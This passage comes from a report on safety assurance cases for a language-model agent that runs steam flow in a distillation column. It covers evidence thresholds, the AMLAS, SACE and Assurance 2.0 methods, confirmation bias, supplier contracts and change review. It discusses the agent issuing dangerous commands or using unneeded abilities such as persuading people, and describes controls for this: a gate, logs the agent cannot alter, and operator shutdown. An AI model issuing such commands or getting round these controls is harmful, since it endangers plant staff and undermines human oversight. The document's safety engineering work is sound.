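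Writing the claims this way shows where the evidence is weakest. To support a claim of 0.12 dangerous commands a year from operation alone, the agent would have to run for 25 years without issuing one. In a simulator, about 880,000 decisions without a dangerous command would be enough, which takes ten days at one decision a second. The strength of that evidence depends almost entirely on whether the simulator includes dangerous conditions as often as they occur in the real column.

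Doubts about one sub-claim can also mean that another has to be stricter. If a tenth of the dangerous commands are within the gate's limits, and the gate fails to stop a tenth of the rest, 19% get through instead of 10%. To keep the same top claim, the case would need evidence that the agent issues no more than about 0.063 dangerous commands a year, instead of 0.12.

The operator also needs to be more confident in each sub-claim than in the argument as a whole. If all seven sub-claims have to be true and the operator is 95% confident in each, with independent doubts, its confidence in the whole argument is about 70%. To reach 95% overall, it would need about 99.3% confidence in each.

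Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking of a conventional system into three tasks: checking that the specification matches the requirements, that the finished system matches the specification, and that anything in the system that no requirement called for is harmless. The last task is particularly hard when the system contains a language model. The column only needs the model to choose a steam flow, but the model may also be able to write programs, send messages and persuade people. Engineers cannot remove these abilities from the model, so they should remove the tools that would let the agent use them on the plant.

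### Methods for building the case

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods that help engineers avoid leaving out parts of such an argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the trained model. It has six stages: define the model's role in the system, set its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model, and check it again after installation.

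For the column, engineers would use the first two stages to turn "do not overpressure the vessel" into requirements such as "do not ask for an increase when the condenser is at capacity, even if the temperature sensor reads 2 °C low". They would then show that the training data include enough examples of hot afternoons and sensor errors, and test the model on data that its developers never used.

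This suits an agent that the supplier trained for the column. An operator that rents a general language model usually cannot complete the data and training stages, because it cannot inspect what the developer did. It could still use the remaining stages, but the assurance case should record the missing evidence as an unresolved doubt.

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the system around the model. Engineers define the operating context, look for hazardous scenarios, and decide what safe operation means in each. They then assure the requirements and design, deal with failures, plan for conditions outside the intended context, and verify the result. Engineers using SACE would ask what happens when the cooling water reaches 29 °C, one degree outside the column's envelope, a question that AMLAS alone might not cover.

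Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed, focuses more on the quality of the argument. A strong case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that would overturn it. Its reasoning should rest on established theories, and critics should test it by arguing against it. In the column's case, "the agent passed 880,000 tests, so it is safe" would not be an acceptable step. The engineers would have to state the theory that connects those tests to real operation, including how often each condition occurs, and then look for ways the theory could fail.

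### The danger of arguing for what one already believes

Leveson, who developed STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who are asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks analysts should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

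The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, treated much of the work as paperwork, and missed serious hazards.

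Engineers at the column would face similar pressure. By the time they write the assurance case, the company may have paid for the agent and promised the savings to its owners. If the agent makes an alarming proposal during shadow running, the engineers will be tempted to call the proposal an early fault that the next version has fixed.

Supporters of assurance cases reply that confirmation bias affects any method in which people judge their own work. A supplier running tests, for example, can choose easy simulations or stop a trial at a convenient moment. A written case at least gives an outsider specific claims to attack, and Assurance 2.0 makes contrary evidence part of the work by requiring people to raise doubts about the case.

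This reply is convincing only if the critics are independent. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch could fill the last column of the table with weak doubts that are easy to answer. The operator should therefore pay a separate team to write the best argument it can that the agent will overpressure the column. The team should have access to the raw records, and the person who approves the launch should read its argument in full. Doubts that nobody can resolve should stay in the case, along with the limit on the agent's authority that makes them tolerable.

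### What the contract should require

Much of the evidence belongs to the supplier, so the operator needs to secure a right to it before signing the contract. CISA recommends that contracts give details of a product's AI features, where its models run and how the supplier uses the plant's data. It also says suppliers should disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and operators should control when AI features are on or off. The table lists contract terms based on this advice and the column's needs.

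| Subject | What the supplier should agree to | Why the column needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Provide every run, including failures and abandoned tests, with the version and settings used | An average score can hide the faults the agent never handles |
| Version control | Identify the model, instructions, tools, hosting software and gate rules behind every decision | Engineers cannot otherwise tell which evidence applies |
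| Notice of changes | Give 90 days' notice, and keep the old version available until the operator accepts the new one | A silent update would invalidate the case without anyone knowing |
| Incident data | Report trips, near misses, false reports and harmful proposals at other sites within a fixed time | Another plant may discover the column's next failure first |
| Control by the operator | Let the operator switch off the agent and keep its logs without the supplier's help | The supplier may be unreachable, or in dispute with the operator |

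The 90-day figure is invented, and the right period depends on how long the plant needs for its tests. The notice requirement also has to bind companies further up the chain. If the supplier rents its model from a developer that changes it without warning, the supplier cannot give the operator notice. An operator that cannot obtain such a commitment could insist on a model it can run on its own computers, or limit the agent to giving advice.

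Records need the same care as the controls. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that logging can itself be a critical function, because investigators depend on it after a failure. Therefore, neither the agent nor the supplier should be able to alter the gate's log.

### Reviewing each change

Process plants already have a procedure called management of change. Before engineers alter equipment or operating methods, they have to assess the effect on safety, update the instructions, train the people affected and get approval. The US rule on process safety management requires this of the plants it covers, but exempts replacements in kind, such as exchanging a worn pump for one with the same specification.

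A new version of an agent should not qualify as a replacement in kind, although its supplier may want to treat it as one, especially if the buttons and the permitted range stay the same. Two pumps are interchangeable because a specification describes everything about them that matters to the plant, and no comparable specification exists for an agent.

Suppose the supplier of the column's agent wants to move from version 3 to version 4, which uses a newer language model. The review could run as follows:

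1. The supplier lists every change, including changes to tools and hosting.
2. Engineers mark each claim in the assurance case that the changes could affect.
3. They repeat the simulator tests, together with every situation in which an earlier version failed.
4. Version 4 runs in shadow while the present controls or version 3 operate the column.
5. Staff learn how the new version behaves, and engineers practise returning to the old one.
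6. A named manager who is not responsible for the savings approves or refuses the change.

If a change only corrects a spelling mistake on the display, reviewers might find at the second step that it affects no claim, and the review could end there. A new model affects the claim about dangerous commands, so the old operating record can only partly support that claim.

A change at the plant, such as a larger steam valve, a new feed, a different alarm limit or fewer staff on the night shift, can invalidate the assurance case even when the agent's version number stays the same. The existing review of such changes should include a question about the agent, and whoever answers it needs access to the case.

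Security updates can create a conflict, because waiting for the full review may leave a known weakness open to attackers. The column ran without the agent before and still can, so the operator can disconnect the agent, install the update and return the column to its present controls until engineers have finished the review. The column uses somewhat more steam in the meantime, and an operator that finds this unacceptable has become more dependent on the agent than its assurance case probably assumed.
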